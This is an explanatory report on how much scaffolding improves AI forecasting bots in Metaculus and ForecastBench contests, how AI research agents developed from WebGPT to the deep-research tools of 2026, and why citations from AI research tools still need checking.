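Anyone can score a forecast once the outcome is known, so performance is easier to measure in forecasting than in most epistemic tasks. Since 2024, developers have entered AI models in public tournaments, some with elaborate scaffolds and some with almost none. The results are the best evidence of how much of a lead a scaffold can give a model.

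### How to score a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the event doesn't happen, the same forecast scores 0.64. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare, because some sets are much easier than others.

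Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, corrects for question difficulty with a peer score, which compares people or bots that answered the same question. If two forecasters gave probabilities p and q to what happened, the first one's score is 100 × ln(p/q). With more than two, each forecaster's score is the average of these comparisons with all the others. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat give 80%, 50% and 40% to an event that happens. Ann is 47 points ahead of Ben and 69 ahead of Cat, so her score is 58. Ben gets −12 and Cat −46. The scores add up to zero, so a bot's score falls when better rivals enter, even if its own forecasts stay the same.

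Metaculus also compares a team of bots directly with a team of Pros, forecasters it selects for their track record and clear explanations. A score of −20 for the bots means they gave about 18% less probability than the Pros to what happened, for example 57% where the Pros gave 70%.

### Inside a forecasting scaffold

A model knows nothing about events after its training data ends, and its answer to the same question can vary a good deal from one try to the next. A forecasting scaffold tries to fix both problems. Designs differ, but a full one has roughly six steps:

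1. **Sub-questions.** The model breaks the question down. To forecast whether a central bank will cut interest rates in June, it might ask what inflation did last month and how the rate-setting committee last voted.
2. **Search.** The model looks for news and data. In a fixed search it writes a few queries at the start and reads whatever comes back. In an agentic search it chooses each query after reading the results of the one before.
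3. **Filtering.** The software drops articles that are irrelevant or out of date.
4. **Repeated forecasts.** Several runs, sometimes with different models, each produce a probability and the reasoning behind it.
5. **Aggregation.** The software takes the mean or median, or another model reads all the reasoning and settles on a figure.
6. **Recalibration.** A formula corrects the final probability for a known bias.

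ForecastBench is the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test of AI forecasters. Cassi AI's system, which led ForecastBench in July 2026, follows the first five steps in roughly this order, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026).

Averaging helps because the Brier score squares each forecast's error. If two runs give 90% and 50% and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.25, an average of 0.13. The averaged forecast of 70% scores 0.09, which is better by 0.04. The difference is the same if the event doesn't happen.

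Recalibration is useful because language models tend to give forecasts too close to 50%. The usual correction, Platt scaling, converts the probability to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), multiplies them by a constant, and converts the result back to a probability. With a constant of √3, a forecast of 70% becomes 81% and 30% becomes 19%. This improves a forecast's score only if the forecast was already on the right side of 50%.

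### From GPT-4 to the AIA Forecaster

In 2023, Schoenegger and Park entered plain GPT-4 in a three-month Metaculus tournament and could not show that it did better than answering 50% every time. In 2024, Halawi and colleagues built a scaffold that searched for news and combined several forecasts, and it approached the accuracy of a human crowd. The same year, Schoenegger and other colleagues reported in a paper on the "silicon crowd" that pooled forecasts from different language models rivalled those of a human crowd.

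Many claims that AI had matched people rested on backtests, in which researchers ask about events that have already happened and try to hide from the model everything published since the date of the imagined forecast. Hiding all the later information is hard. In one case, a search for information about a company's shares with a cutoff of July 2024 returned the July 2025 price, because the search service took the figure from a live price display on a web page.

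In a May 2026 literature review, Metaculus distrusted backtest-based claims that AI systems had matched top forecasters. One 2024 system had scored 0.0934 on 177 past questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd (lower is better). But it was ahead only after Platt scaling, which its makers had not applied to the crowd's forecasts, and Halawi found that the result did not hold up on other questions. Out-of-date cutoffs and wrongly dated articles could also have revealed some answers.

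Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, took more care over leakage. They built their system at the investment firm Bridgewater, mostly on OpenAI's o3. After checking 502 search results by hand, they estimated that about 1.65% of all results leaked later information. Removing every result their automatic detector flagged made the Brier score only 0.17% worse. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b seemed to beat every other model they tried, but they found that this was a false success, because about 17% of its news queries had leaked information about the event.

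On 498 ForecastBench questions the full system scored 0.1076, against 0.1110 for the median of a group of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The difference was too small to be statistically significant. OpenAI's o3 without the scaffold scored 0.1221. The researchers also tested partial versions of the system on the same questions:

| Version of the system | Brier score |
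|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| Fixed search | 0.1174 |
| Agentic search, same provider | 0.1140 |
| Agentic search and a supervisor | 0.1125 |
| Full system, with recalibration | 0.1076 |

Search accounts for more than half of the improvement in the table and recalibration for about a third. The gain from search depended heavily on the method and provider. A fixed search with a weaker provider scored 0.1217, barely better than no search, which may be why earlier studies found no benefit from search. Market prices may also have hidden the benefit. ForecastBench gives forecasters the price from a prediction market, where people trade on whether an event will happen, and that price already reflects much of the news.

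Averaging ten runs instead of using one improved the score from 0.1182 to 0.1140. Adding a supervisor, a further model call that reviews all ten runs, helped only when it looked for disagreements between the runs and searched for facts to settle them. This version replaced the average only when it was highly confident in the change. A supervisor that just weighed the ten forecasts and wrote its own scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average, because it gave too much weight to outliers.

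The backtest may understate the value of search. On 64 prediction markets that were still open when the system made its forecasts, it scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without. The score without search is far worse than it would have gotten by answering 50% every time. The sample is small, but the model could not have looked up the answers.

The choice of model also made a large difference. Alur and colleagues ran the scaffold, minus the supervisor, with several models on 1,610 harder questions from busy prediction markets. GPT-4o scored 0.1485 and o3 scored 0.1242 (lower is better). That gap of 0.024 is more than three times the 0.007 by which the full system beat o3 alone on the same questions. GPT-5, though newer than o3, did worse, at 0.1412, so a new model may do worse inside a scaffold that worked well with an older one. The market price scored 0.1106, better than the full system's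 0.1258, and a weighted average of the two scored 0.106.

### One prompt against many scaffolds

Since mid-2024, Metaculus has run something close to a natural experiment in its bot tournaments. It enters simple one-prompt bots in each tournament that differ mainly in their underlying model. Each bot searches for news, reads a prompt of about 30 lines, forecasts five times, and submits the combined result. Metaculus has kept the prompt nearly unchanged, while other entrants can build whatever scaffold they like. The table gives the best one-prompt bot in each season and, where Metaculus made the comparison, the bot team's score against the Pros.

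| Season | Best one-prompt bot | Bot team against Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 4th of 55 (GPT-4o) | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | 6th of 44 (o1-preview) | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | 1st of 45 (o1) | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | 2nd of 96 (o3) | −20.0 |
| Fall 2025 | 14th of 134 | no comparison |
| Spring 2026 | 18th of 173 (GPT-5.1) | −1.25 |

In Fall 2025 the best baseline placed 14th, or 10th if a modified version with agentic search counts as a baseline.

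Until mid-2025, the model seemed to matter far more than the scaffold. In late 2024, Metaculus compared four bots that differed only in their model and found that the newer models forecast better. Its GPT-4o bot fell from 4th place to 17th, then 44th of 45, then 82nd of 96, with only small changes to its prompt and news source. After the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus concluded that the model was the most important factor and that further prompting and infrastructure gave marginal gains.

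The early rankings make scaffolds look weaker than they were, because a simple bot with an expensive model was beating complicated bots with cheaper ones. Most rivals avoided o1 and o3 because of their cost. Wilson and Bash, who ran the analysis for the first quarter of 2025, acknowledged that they could not tell how much a good scaffold would have added to o1.

By Fall 2025, 34 of the 39 bot makers who answered a survey were using a frontier model, and Metaculus found that differences between scaffolds had come to matter much more. The one-prompt bots fell in the rankings at about the same time. Part of that fall is due to the larger field, since ranks of 14th out of 134 and 18th out of 173 are both just inside the top 11%. But only 1 of 54 outside entrants beat the best one-prompt bot in Q2 2025, compared with 17 of 111 in Spring 2026.

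The Spring 2026 rankings have the opposite bias, because Metaculus's rivals had better models than its own bots. Metaculus kept its bots fixed all season, and the best of them used GPT-5.1. Outside entrants could upgrade during the season, and nine of the ten highest-placed survey respondents reported using the newer GPT-5.4. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that using GPT-5.4 was more strongly linked to a bot's score than any other feature in the survey, although none of the 33 links tested was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Some of the apparent improvement in scaffolding in 2026 therefore came from better models.

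Changing a single setting can also improve forecasts as much as adding a good deal of software. In the same tournament, Metaculus ran eight models at both normal and higher reasoning effort, and all eight scored better at the higher setting. GPT-5.1's score rose from 4.6 points to 11.3, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 6.2 to 8.9. In the second quarter of 2025, the same change had produced mixed results, and o3 did worse with it.

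Surveys of bot makers give some clues about which parts of a scaffold help. Prize winners in Fall 2025 made about 28 model calls per question, against 7 for the others, and drew on more sources of research. Over a third of the winners looked up similar questions that had already resolved, while none of the others did. But careful builders probably do several of these things at once, so we can't tell from the survey which of them raised the score. Switching search providers made no consistent difference over three seasons.

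Aggregating more forecasts doesn't always help. In Spring 2026, teams of the best 2 to 10 bots scored about −2 against the Pros, while the top bot alone scored −4.5. Larger teams did worse as weaker bots joined. Reliability also matters. One of the best open-source bots lost 80 points on a single question because it confused the units.

### How much does a better prompt help?

Prompts are the easiest part of a scaffold to change, and Wilson, an engineer at Metaculus, tested how much they matter. An optimiser wrote 25 prompts, tried them on 112 questions, then altered and combined the best five to make 25 more, repeating the process until it had tested 100. Wilson then ran the best few on 230 new questions. To avoid waiting for outcomes, he calculated the forecasts' expected scores by treating the Metaculus community's forecast as the true probability. On this scale, answering 50% to every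 question scores 0, and matching the community exactly scores 38.8.

| Model | Usual prompt | Best optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.4 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 | 18.1 |

The weakest model improved the most, GPT-4.1 improved moderately, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did not improve. Prompts written for GPT-4.1 also helped two other OpenAI models but made DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 worse.

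GPT-4.1's gain did not carry over to live questions. In Fall 2025, its optimised prompt averaged 2.8 points on about 350 questions, while the usual prompt averaged 4.7. The optimiser had rewarded agreement with the community, which is a poor target for a bot that might outperform it. But in Spring 2026, a GPT-4.1 bot with an optimised prompt came 7th among Metaculus's own 65 bots, ahead of several that used newer models.

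### Is a good scaffold worth nine months?

In its May 2026 review, Metaculus estimated that good scaffolding is worth about nine months of progress in underlying models. In Fall 2025, the five best scaffolded bots beat their one-prompt baseline by 5 to 11 points per question, and frontier models with the standard prompt were improving by about 0.9 points a month. At that pace, the scaffolded bots' lead equals about 6 to 12 months of model progress. Both the bots and the baseline used GPT-5, so the comparison avoids the mismatch between models that distorts the rankings.

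Metaculus picked the top five bots after seeing the scores. Some bots come top partly through luck, so picking them this way makes the scaffold's contribution look bigger than it is. How much bigger depends on how many good bots competed. In Spring 2026 the margin of error for a leading bot was about 4 points either way. If 20 equally good bots competed with that margin, and their luck were independent, the best five would score on average about 2.6 points above their true level. Subtracting this from both ends of the range leaves a lead of roughly 3 to 9 months.

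The baseline biases the nine-month figure in the other direction, because Metaculus's simple bots already search for news and combine five forecasts. The figure therefore measures how much a good scaffold adds to a basic one. A model with no scaffold would be much further behind, as the AIA Forecaster's live test without search showed. That gap can't be properly expressed in months, because a later model without search would still lack information about last week's news.

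The pace of 0.9 points a month assumes steady improvement. If models were improving twice as fast, the same 5 to 11 points would equal only 2.8 to 6.1 months of model improvement. Metaculus used the same kind of straight-line projection to estimate that its one-prompt bots would overtake the Pros around June 2027, and warned that progress could speed up or slow down.

The AIA Forecaster provides a rough check from different data. On ForecastBench, its Brier score was 0.0145 points better than plain o3's. The Forecasting Research Institute had measured frontier models improving by 0.016 points a year, after adjusting for question difficulty, so the scaffold's gain equals about 11 months of model progress. However, the two figures come from different sets of questions, and a third of the scaffold's gain came from recalibration, which takes one line of code.

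Alexander (2026) gives a shorter lead in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. He wrote in November that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were "only about six months behind" the specialised forecasters and would match top humans by the end of the year, but he shows no calculation. His comparison also differs from Metaculus's because some specialised forecasters use models fine-tuned on resolved questions as well as scaffolds.

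These estimates all put the lead at roughly a few months to a year, but they don't show that it is shrinking. Alexander's figure is lower and more recent, but he measured something different. The Metaculus rankings show scaffolded bots pulling further ahead of one-prompt bots after mid-2025. Wilson thinks models have become clearly better at using forecasting scaffolds since Fall 2025. If he is right, newer models can make a good scaffold more valuable, even as they learn to do some of its steps themselves.

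### Have AI forecasters caught up with the best humans?

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. Cassi's system did not differ significantly from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), and neither did systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, which often call for judgement about one-off events.

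Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the human forecasts came from a single round in July 2024. The superforecasters had worked largely alone in that round and made few updates. They normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts, and Good Judgment cites research showing that teams forecast better than individuals. The institute had itself warned that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

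Good Judgment also suspected that the leading systems were copying market prices. Forecasters on ForecastBench see the price for each market question, and the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested what the market scores measure by comparing 527 entries with the market price they had received. Of these, 442 scored significantly worse than if they had submitted the price unchanged. After correction for the number of tests, none scored significantly better, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. On the benchmark's index, where higher is better, copying the price would earn 70.9 points, while the superforecasters had 75.6 and Cassi 76.6. Copying therefore explains much of what ordinary entries achieve but probably not all of Cassi's score. The superforecasters had seen the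 prices too, so copying doesn't favour the machines over them.

Live competitions avoid the problem of an old human baseline. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) reports that an AI system from the company Preseen came third in a recent Metaculus Cup, behind two humans. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that by August AI agents held five of the top ten places in the next Cup. Each contest has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part.

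The contests between bots and Pros are a better test. In Spring 2026 the bot team scored −1.25 over 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. A year earlier the bots had clearly lost. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the following season, with a p-value of 0.935. Any remaining gap between the teams is probably small, though neither result proves that they are equal. Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

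Parity on these questions may not extend to others. Alexander reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Decision-makers often need this kind of forecast. Both AI and human forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. AI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics in 2026, after both had put the chance of that at 5% in the summer.

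The Pro contests also give a rough estimate of how much scaffolding contributed to recent progress. The bot team gained about 19 points on the Pros between Q2 2025 and Spring 2026. The midpoints of the two tournaments are a little over nine months apart, so at Metaculus's rate of 0.9 points a month, better models would account for about 8 points. That leaves about 10 points, slightly more than half, for better scaffolds and everything else. The sampling error on the total gain is about 9 points either way, so the remainder could be anywhere from 1 to 20. Models may also have improved faster than 0.9 points a month, and the second contest had fewer multiple-choice questions, on which the bots had done worst.

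Scaffolding accounts for less of the progress before mid-2025 than after it. Three of the ten bots on the Q2 2025 team were Metaculus's own one-prompt entries, but the Spring 2026 team had none.

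## What was missing between literature search tools and autonomous research agents?

Forecasting bots search for news and turn it into a single number. Research tools turn what they find into pages of text, which is harder to do and much harder to score. A literature search tool finds papers or passages on a topic and may summarise them. A research agent takes a question, works out what to look up, and returns a finished report.

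OpenAI had a model that could browse the web in December 2021 but did not release its research agent, deep research, until February 2025. Those 38 months count as lag only to the extent that earlier models could have done the same work with a better scaffold.

### A language model with a browser

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes training GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. At each step, the software gave the model the question, the text of the current page and a short summary of its progress, which was its only memory of earlier steps. The model replied with one command, such as searching Bing, following a link or saving a quotation. After at most 100 commands, it wrote a paragraph-length answer from the saved quotations.

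GPT-3 could not yet use these commands, so the researchers trained it on about 6,000 recordings of people using the same browser. They also trained a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, as OpenAI later did for ChatGPT. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one the second model scored highest. The questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Judges preferred WebGPT's answers 56% of the time over those written by the people who had demonstrated the browser, and 69% of the time over the highest-voted Reddit answers.

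WebGPT needed to generate many answers to each question to do this well. Judges preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer 68% of the time. If preferences work like chess ratings, a single answer would have beaten the demonstrators' answers about 37% of the time. Generating dozens of answers to every question would have made a free public service expensive to run.

OpenAI kept WebGPT as a research project, and ChatGPT could not search the web when it came out almost a year later. The tools people could use therefore lagged behind what models could do for short answers with sources, but WebGPT could not have written a literature review.

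### Search-based assistants

Elicit, which the nonprofit Ought was developing at about the same time, had a narrower purpose. A user typed in a question and got a list of papers with a short summary of each. Assistants of this kind work through their steps in a fixed order. Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, document an elaborate version:

1. In advance, the software splits 45 million open-access papers into 250-word passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
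2. It converts the user's question in the same way and retrieves the 100 closest passages. It adds results from a keyword search and a web search.
3. A ranking model reads each passage together with the question and scores its relevance. The software keeps the best passages, with no more than three from any one paper.
4. A language model writes a draft with citations to those passages.
5. The model makes up to three comments on its own draft, searches again if something is missing, and revises.
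6. It checks that claims needing a source have one.

Assistants simpler than autonomous research agents stop once they have written a draft. In one test, 16 scientists compared AI answers with answers that had each taken other experts about an hour to write. They preferred GPT-4o's answers to the experts' only 32% of the time when the model worked alone. Running GPT-4o within OpenScholar's scaffold raised that to 70%.

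PaperQA2, built by the research organisation FutureHouse, falls between a literature search tool and an autonomous research agent. In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) let a model choose when to search for papers, follow citations from one paper to another, gather evidence or write an answer. When it gathered evidence, a language model summarised what each promising passage said about the question and scored its relevance, so that only useful material was used to write the answer.

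PaperQA2 correctly answered 66.0% of 248 multiple-choice questions whose answers appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. People with a doctorate or studying for one, who had about a week and their institutions' access to papers, answered 67.7% correctly. PaperQA2 declined to answer more than a fifth of the questions. When it did answer, it was right 85.2% of the time, against 73.8% for the people.

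Accuracy fell significantly when the researchers forced the model to use its tools in a fixed order. They think this is because an agent that chooses its own steps can change its search terms when a search finds little. But the model rarely needed to, since the most accurate runs averaged 1.26 searches per question.

### Research agents

Google launched its Deep Research in December 2024, and OpenAI's followed less than two months later. Both do roughly the following:

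1. **Agree on the task.** Google's agent writes a research plan for the user to revise or approve, according to Google's *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*. OpenAI's asks the user clarifying questions.
2. **Search and read.** The agent runs a search, opens pages and takes in what they contain.
3. **Revise the plan.** It decides what to look for next from what it has just read. It may abandon a dead end or follow up an unexpected lead.
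4. **Repeat.** This goes on for several minutes, or from 5 to 30 in OpenAI's case.
5. **Write.** The agent produces a report with links to its sources.

Autonomous research agents choose the order of their own searches. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, Josh Tobin, a leader of Deep Research, recalled building agents at a startup by connecting model calls in a sequence that people had designed. This produced prototypes quickly, but they broke down in real use because nobody could foresee every situation. For Deep Research, OpenAI instead used reinforcement learning to train a version of its o3 model on browsing tasks created for the purpose. Google also trained its models to break a complex question into smaller tasks.

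Some later systems divide the work among several agents. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Liu, 2026) describes a system in which several planning agents explore the topic and agree on a plan. Other agents then research and draft the sections in parallel, and the system reviews the whole report to identify passages that need more work. In development tests, combining several planners' views helped, but refining the plan further had mixed effects.

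The table shows how much work users could hand over as these tools developed.

| Tool | What the user could hand over | What the user still had to do |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, December 2021 (not a public product) | Finding sources for a paragraph-length answer | Everything longer, and noticing false assumptions in the question |
| Early Elicit | Finding papers and getting the gist of each | Reading, comparing and writing |
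| PaperQA2, September 2024 | A factual question that requires searching full papers | Choosing the questions and the outline of any longer article |
| OpenScholar, November 2024 | A literature question that needs several papers | Reading papers that are not open access |
| Google's Deep Research, December 2024 | Planning, repeated searching and a first report | Approving the plan and judging the report |
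| OpenAI's deep research, February 2025 | Several hours of research on the open web | Supplying closed sources and telling reliable claims from rumours |
| Agents of mid-2026 | Searching the user's own library subscriptions | Deciding which sources matter and what they add up to |

At every stage, the user also had to check the result.

### How much of the 38 months was lag?

Models that could browse the web, and reinforcement learning to train them, already existed in 2021. WebGPT (Nakano et al., 2021) could search, read and cite sources. Judges preferred the version trained with reinforcement learning to the one trained only on demonstrations 58% of the time, but this advantage mostly disappeared when the system chose among 64 answers.

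More demonstrations would probably not have been enough. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised WebGPT's predicted score by about 0.13 points, on a scale where a one-point lead means judges prefer an answer 73% of the time. At that rate, a one-point gain would have taken more than a million demonstrations.

The PaperQA2 experiments are better evidence that the models themselves were too weak. Using GPT-3.5 Turbo or the open model Llama 3 70B to summarise passages lowered accuracy compared with skipping the step, while using GPT-4 Turbo raised it. Skarlinski and colleagues infer that a model can usefully filter evidence only if it understands text well enough.

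GPT-4 Turbo came out in November 2023, 23 months after WebGPT. If the original GPT-4 was already good enough, the gap was 15 months. Either way, a careful literature agent would probably have failed in 2022, whatever its scaffold. But this threshold comes from one step of one design, and a different design might have worked with a weaker model.

The remaining 15 to 23 months were not all lag. Isa Fulford, who started the deep research project, told Sequoia Capital that about a year before the launch OpenAI was having success with reasoning models. She said that "we finally had models, or a way of training models" for long research tasks. Her team then built a demonstration, collected tasks and trained the agent. Tobin thought the quality of those data sets was one of the hidden keys to its success. According to OpenAI's *Deep research system card* (2025), they included tasks with known answers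 that software could grade, whereas WebGPT had learned from predictions of what people would like. (Researchers still dispute how far such training adds abilities and how far it draws them out.)

OpenAI launched deep research before it released o3, the underlying model, so there was no lag after the model's public release. Counted from when OpenAI had a suitable training method, the lag was about a year, and the team spent much of that year on work the product needed.

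Short memory and high running costs mattered less. WebGPT could retain only what fitted in its summary, but later scaffolds eased this limit. PaperQA2 condenses each passage, and LongCat gives the agent working on each section a separate context. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) called the agent very compute-intensive, and OpenAI at first offered it only to Pro subscribers, with up to 100 queries a month. It gave free users five queries a month 81 days later, after making a cheaper version with a smaller model. Cost therefore delayed wide access by less than three months, though it still limited how much people could use the tool.

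Google's earlier launch and the many copies that followed OpenAI's Deep Research suggest that rivals could build something similar with what they already had. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, built its own version soon after OpenAI's launch, using existing models rather than training one for web tasks. The Decoder's *Hugging Face works to replicate OpenAI's Deep Research capabilities* reports that on GAIA, a set of practical questions that require browsing and reasoning, this version scored higher than Microsoft's earlier agent, Magentic-One (46%), but lower than OpenAI's (67%).

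OpenAI's lead on GAIA was also smaller than the launch of deep research suggested. Deep research scored 67.4% on a single attempt, and the previous best system had scored 63.6%. Existing models therefore already had much of the ability to find facts before February 2025. But GAIA doesn't test whether a system can write a good report, and the people who copied deep research already knew that the design worked and that customers wanted it.

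Open agents trained for research took longer to arrive than these quick copies. Alibaba released Tongyi DeepResearch in 2025, and McConnon reports in *Deep research on a dime* that it rose to the top of Hugging Face's list of most downloaded models. Search fees had been one obstacle to training such agents, because an agent may make hundreds of searches in a single practice attempt. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues cut these fees from $4,548 to $17.52 by collecting relevant web pages once and letting the model practise on the local copy.

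Their model has only 4 billion parameters, about a fortieth as many as GPT-3. It averaged 49.3 across ten tests of research ability, within a point of a general model nearly 100 times its size. So a large model was not essential by 2026, but the small one started from far better pretraining than anyone had in 2021.

### Full texts behind paywalls

Research agents lacked access to many articles, a problem that better models alone could not fix. When OpenAI launched deep research, it could use only the open web and files the user uploaded. OpenAI said at the time that it planned to add subscription sources, and a year later it let users connect the agent to any app. OpenScholar had only abstracts for papers that were not open access. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) estimates that agents limited to open-access literature may miss about half of the relevant papers, depending on the field.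 *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) adds that AI-written reviews tend to leave out books, book chapters and older work.

In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) measured how much access matters. They started from a published review of research on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. Its writers had found 102 articles containing the phrase "Spanish plume". In the summer of 2026, five AI tools searched for the same articles. The best found 42, and all five together found 57.

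The researchers then ran two coding agents on the same prompt, with and without a university library login. These agents work on the user's own computer and can use a browser in which the user is signed in.

| Agent | Articles found without login | Articles found with login |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI) | 42 of 102 | 82 of 102 |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 15 of 102 | 79 of 102 |

Most of the gain came from journals on the publisher Wiley's platform. There were also barriers other than paywalls. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code, which found none of the society's 11 articles without the login. The site didn't block Codex, which found 8. Wiley offers some older articles only as scanned images, so a search can't match words inside them. Web of Science, a subscription index, searches only titles, abstracts and keywords.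 It returned 11 results for the phrase, while Google Scholar, which searches full texts, returned 183.

This test probably overstates how much a login helps with an ordinary search. Of the 102 articles, 84 mention the Spanish plume only in passing, so an agent usually needed the full text to find the phrase. A researcher looking for the main papers on a topic can often find them from their abstracts. Even so, the login made a large difference without any change to the model, and a better model would not have replaced it.

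*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that any work presented as public knowledge should be readable by both people and machines, because agents can neither build on papers they can't reach nor check new results against them. Even when agents have access to a paper, they often have to process the whole PDF to find one passage, which is slow and expensive. *DeepXiv-SDK* (2026) describes a service that lets an agent look at a paper's header first, then a section, and then the evidence it needs.

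### What do the agents of 2026 cover?

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agents on 144 research questions. The researchers built trees of linked Wikipedia topics and had a model turn parts of each tree into a question. They then checked each report for about 300 specific relations between topics, which the agents had not seen. The test uses only knowledge from Wikipedia, so paywalls can't explain the gaps they found.

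The researchers scored each report on breadth (how many of the main directions it covered) and depth (how far it followed each chain of related facts). The overall score combines the two, so a report weak on either scores poorly.

Claude Opus 5 with ordinary web search came first, at 57.0%. Dedicated research products did not do clearly better than general models with search from the same companies:

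| Company | Dedicated research agent | General model with web search |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 49.5% (o3 Deep Research) | 47.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Perplexity | 46.1% (Sonar Deep Research) | 44.8% (Sonar Reasoning Pro) |
| Alibaba | 35.2% (Qwen Deep Research) | 36.5% (Qwen3.8 Max) |

In the OpenAI figures, a general model has nearly caught up with a specialised agent, so much of the specialised work may no longer be needed. But the agent runs on o3, a model from early 2025, and still scored slightly higher than a much newer model. The figures could therefore also mean that its training and workflow improved its result on this test by more than a year of general progress would have. Part of its lead could come from writing longer reports, which have room for more of the 300 relations.

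A report that scores 57% hasn't necessarily left out 43% of what a reader needed, because a good report on a broad question can reasonably skip many of the links between Wikipedia pages. Still, experts' ratings of 72 reports put them in much the same order as the scores did. Claude's lead is less certain, because an earlier Claude model helped write the questions and criteria. When the researchers rebuilt ten cases with another company's model, Claude still came first among the four agents they retested, but its lead over second-placed Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6.

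A report can be comprehensive without being insightful, so some tests score both. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one such test, DeepResearch Bench, which sets 100 tasks in 22 fields and compares each report with an expert's for comprehensiveness, insight, readability and instruction-following.

Al Kalbani and colleagues tested synthesis more directly by giving three tools PDFs of all 102 Spanish plume articles, so access was not a problem. Each tool wrote a critical synthesis on ten themes. Two experts scored the results from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written each one.

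| Tool | Accuracy (lead author of the human review / independent expert) | Insight (same order) |
|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM (Google) | 4.2 / 3.7 | 3.4 / 2.3 |
| Codex | 3.7 / 3.8 | 3.2 / 2.4 |
| Claude Code | 4.3 / 3.6 | 4.2 / 2.5 |

The researchers concluded that the tools reported the literature without synthesising it effectively. The independent expert's scores support this better than those of the lead author, who gave Claude Code 4.2 for insight. Because there were only two reviewers and one topic, the disagreement between the reviewers is as notable as their average score.

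The researchers also attribute some of the weakness to their own prompt. It required a source for every claim and penalised unsupported statements but did not reward justified interpretation, so the tools gave cautious answers. A better prompt might have got more insight from the same models.

The tools had more trouble judging how relevant each article was. In a separate task, all three correctly identified the 18 articles that discuss the Spanish plume in substance. But of the 84 articles that mention it only in passing, Claude Code also put 40% in that group, NotebookLM 77% and Codex 79%. A reader who relied on these classifications would greatly overestimate how much research had been done on the topic.

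## Why must professionals still check what AI research tools produce?

AI research agents often cite pages that don't support their claims, and a report full of links can look as if someone has already checked it. A lawyer, scientist or analyst therefore has to check the citations before relying on the report, and this can use up the time the tool saved.

### Three kinds of citation error

A citation can point to a source that doesn't exist. It can also point to a real source but get the name, date, page or quoted words wrong. Even when every detail is right, the source may not support the claim.

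A model working from memory writes a reference as it writes any other text, by predicting one likely fragment after another. It usually gets the name and year of a famous court case right because they appear many times in its training data. For an obscure case, it may produce a plausible name, volume and page number that refer to nothing. It can also get part of a real reference right and the rest wrong. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes a lawyer who cited a case called Tinch with a database number that belongs to a case called Dolberry.

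With retrieval, software finds documents and gives their text to the model, which removes much of the need to write references from memory. But the model can still misread the text. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, asked Lexis+ AI, a research tool from the legal publisher LexisNexis, for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. The tool offered a real case that a different judge had decided.

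| Error | Does retrieval prevent it? | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | Mostly, if the software allows only sources that the tool has opened | Looking the source up |
| Real source, wrong details | Partly, if the software copies the details from the source's record | Looking up names and dates; opening the text for quotations and page numbers |
| Real source that doesn't support the claim | No | Reading the source |

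Unsupported claims are more likely when the model sees little of each source. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) found that a small model's citations became more faithful when it saw 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400.

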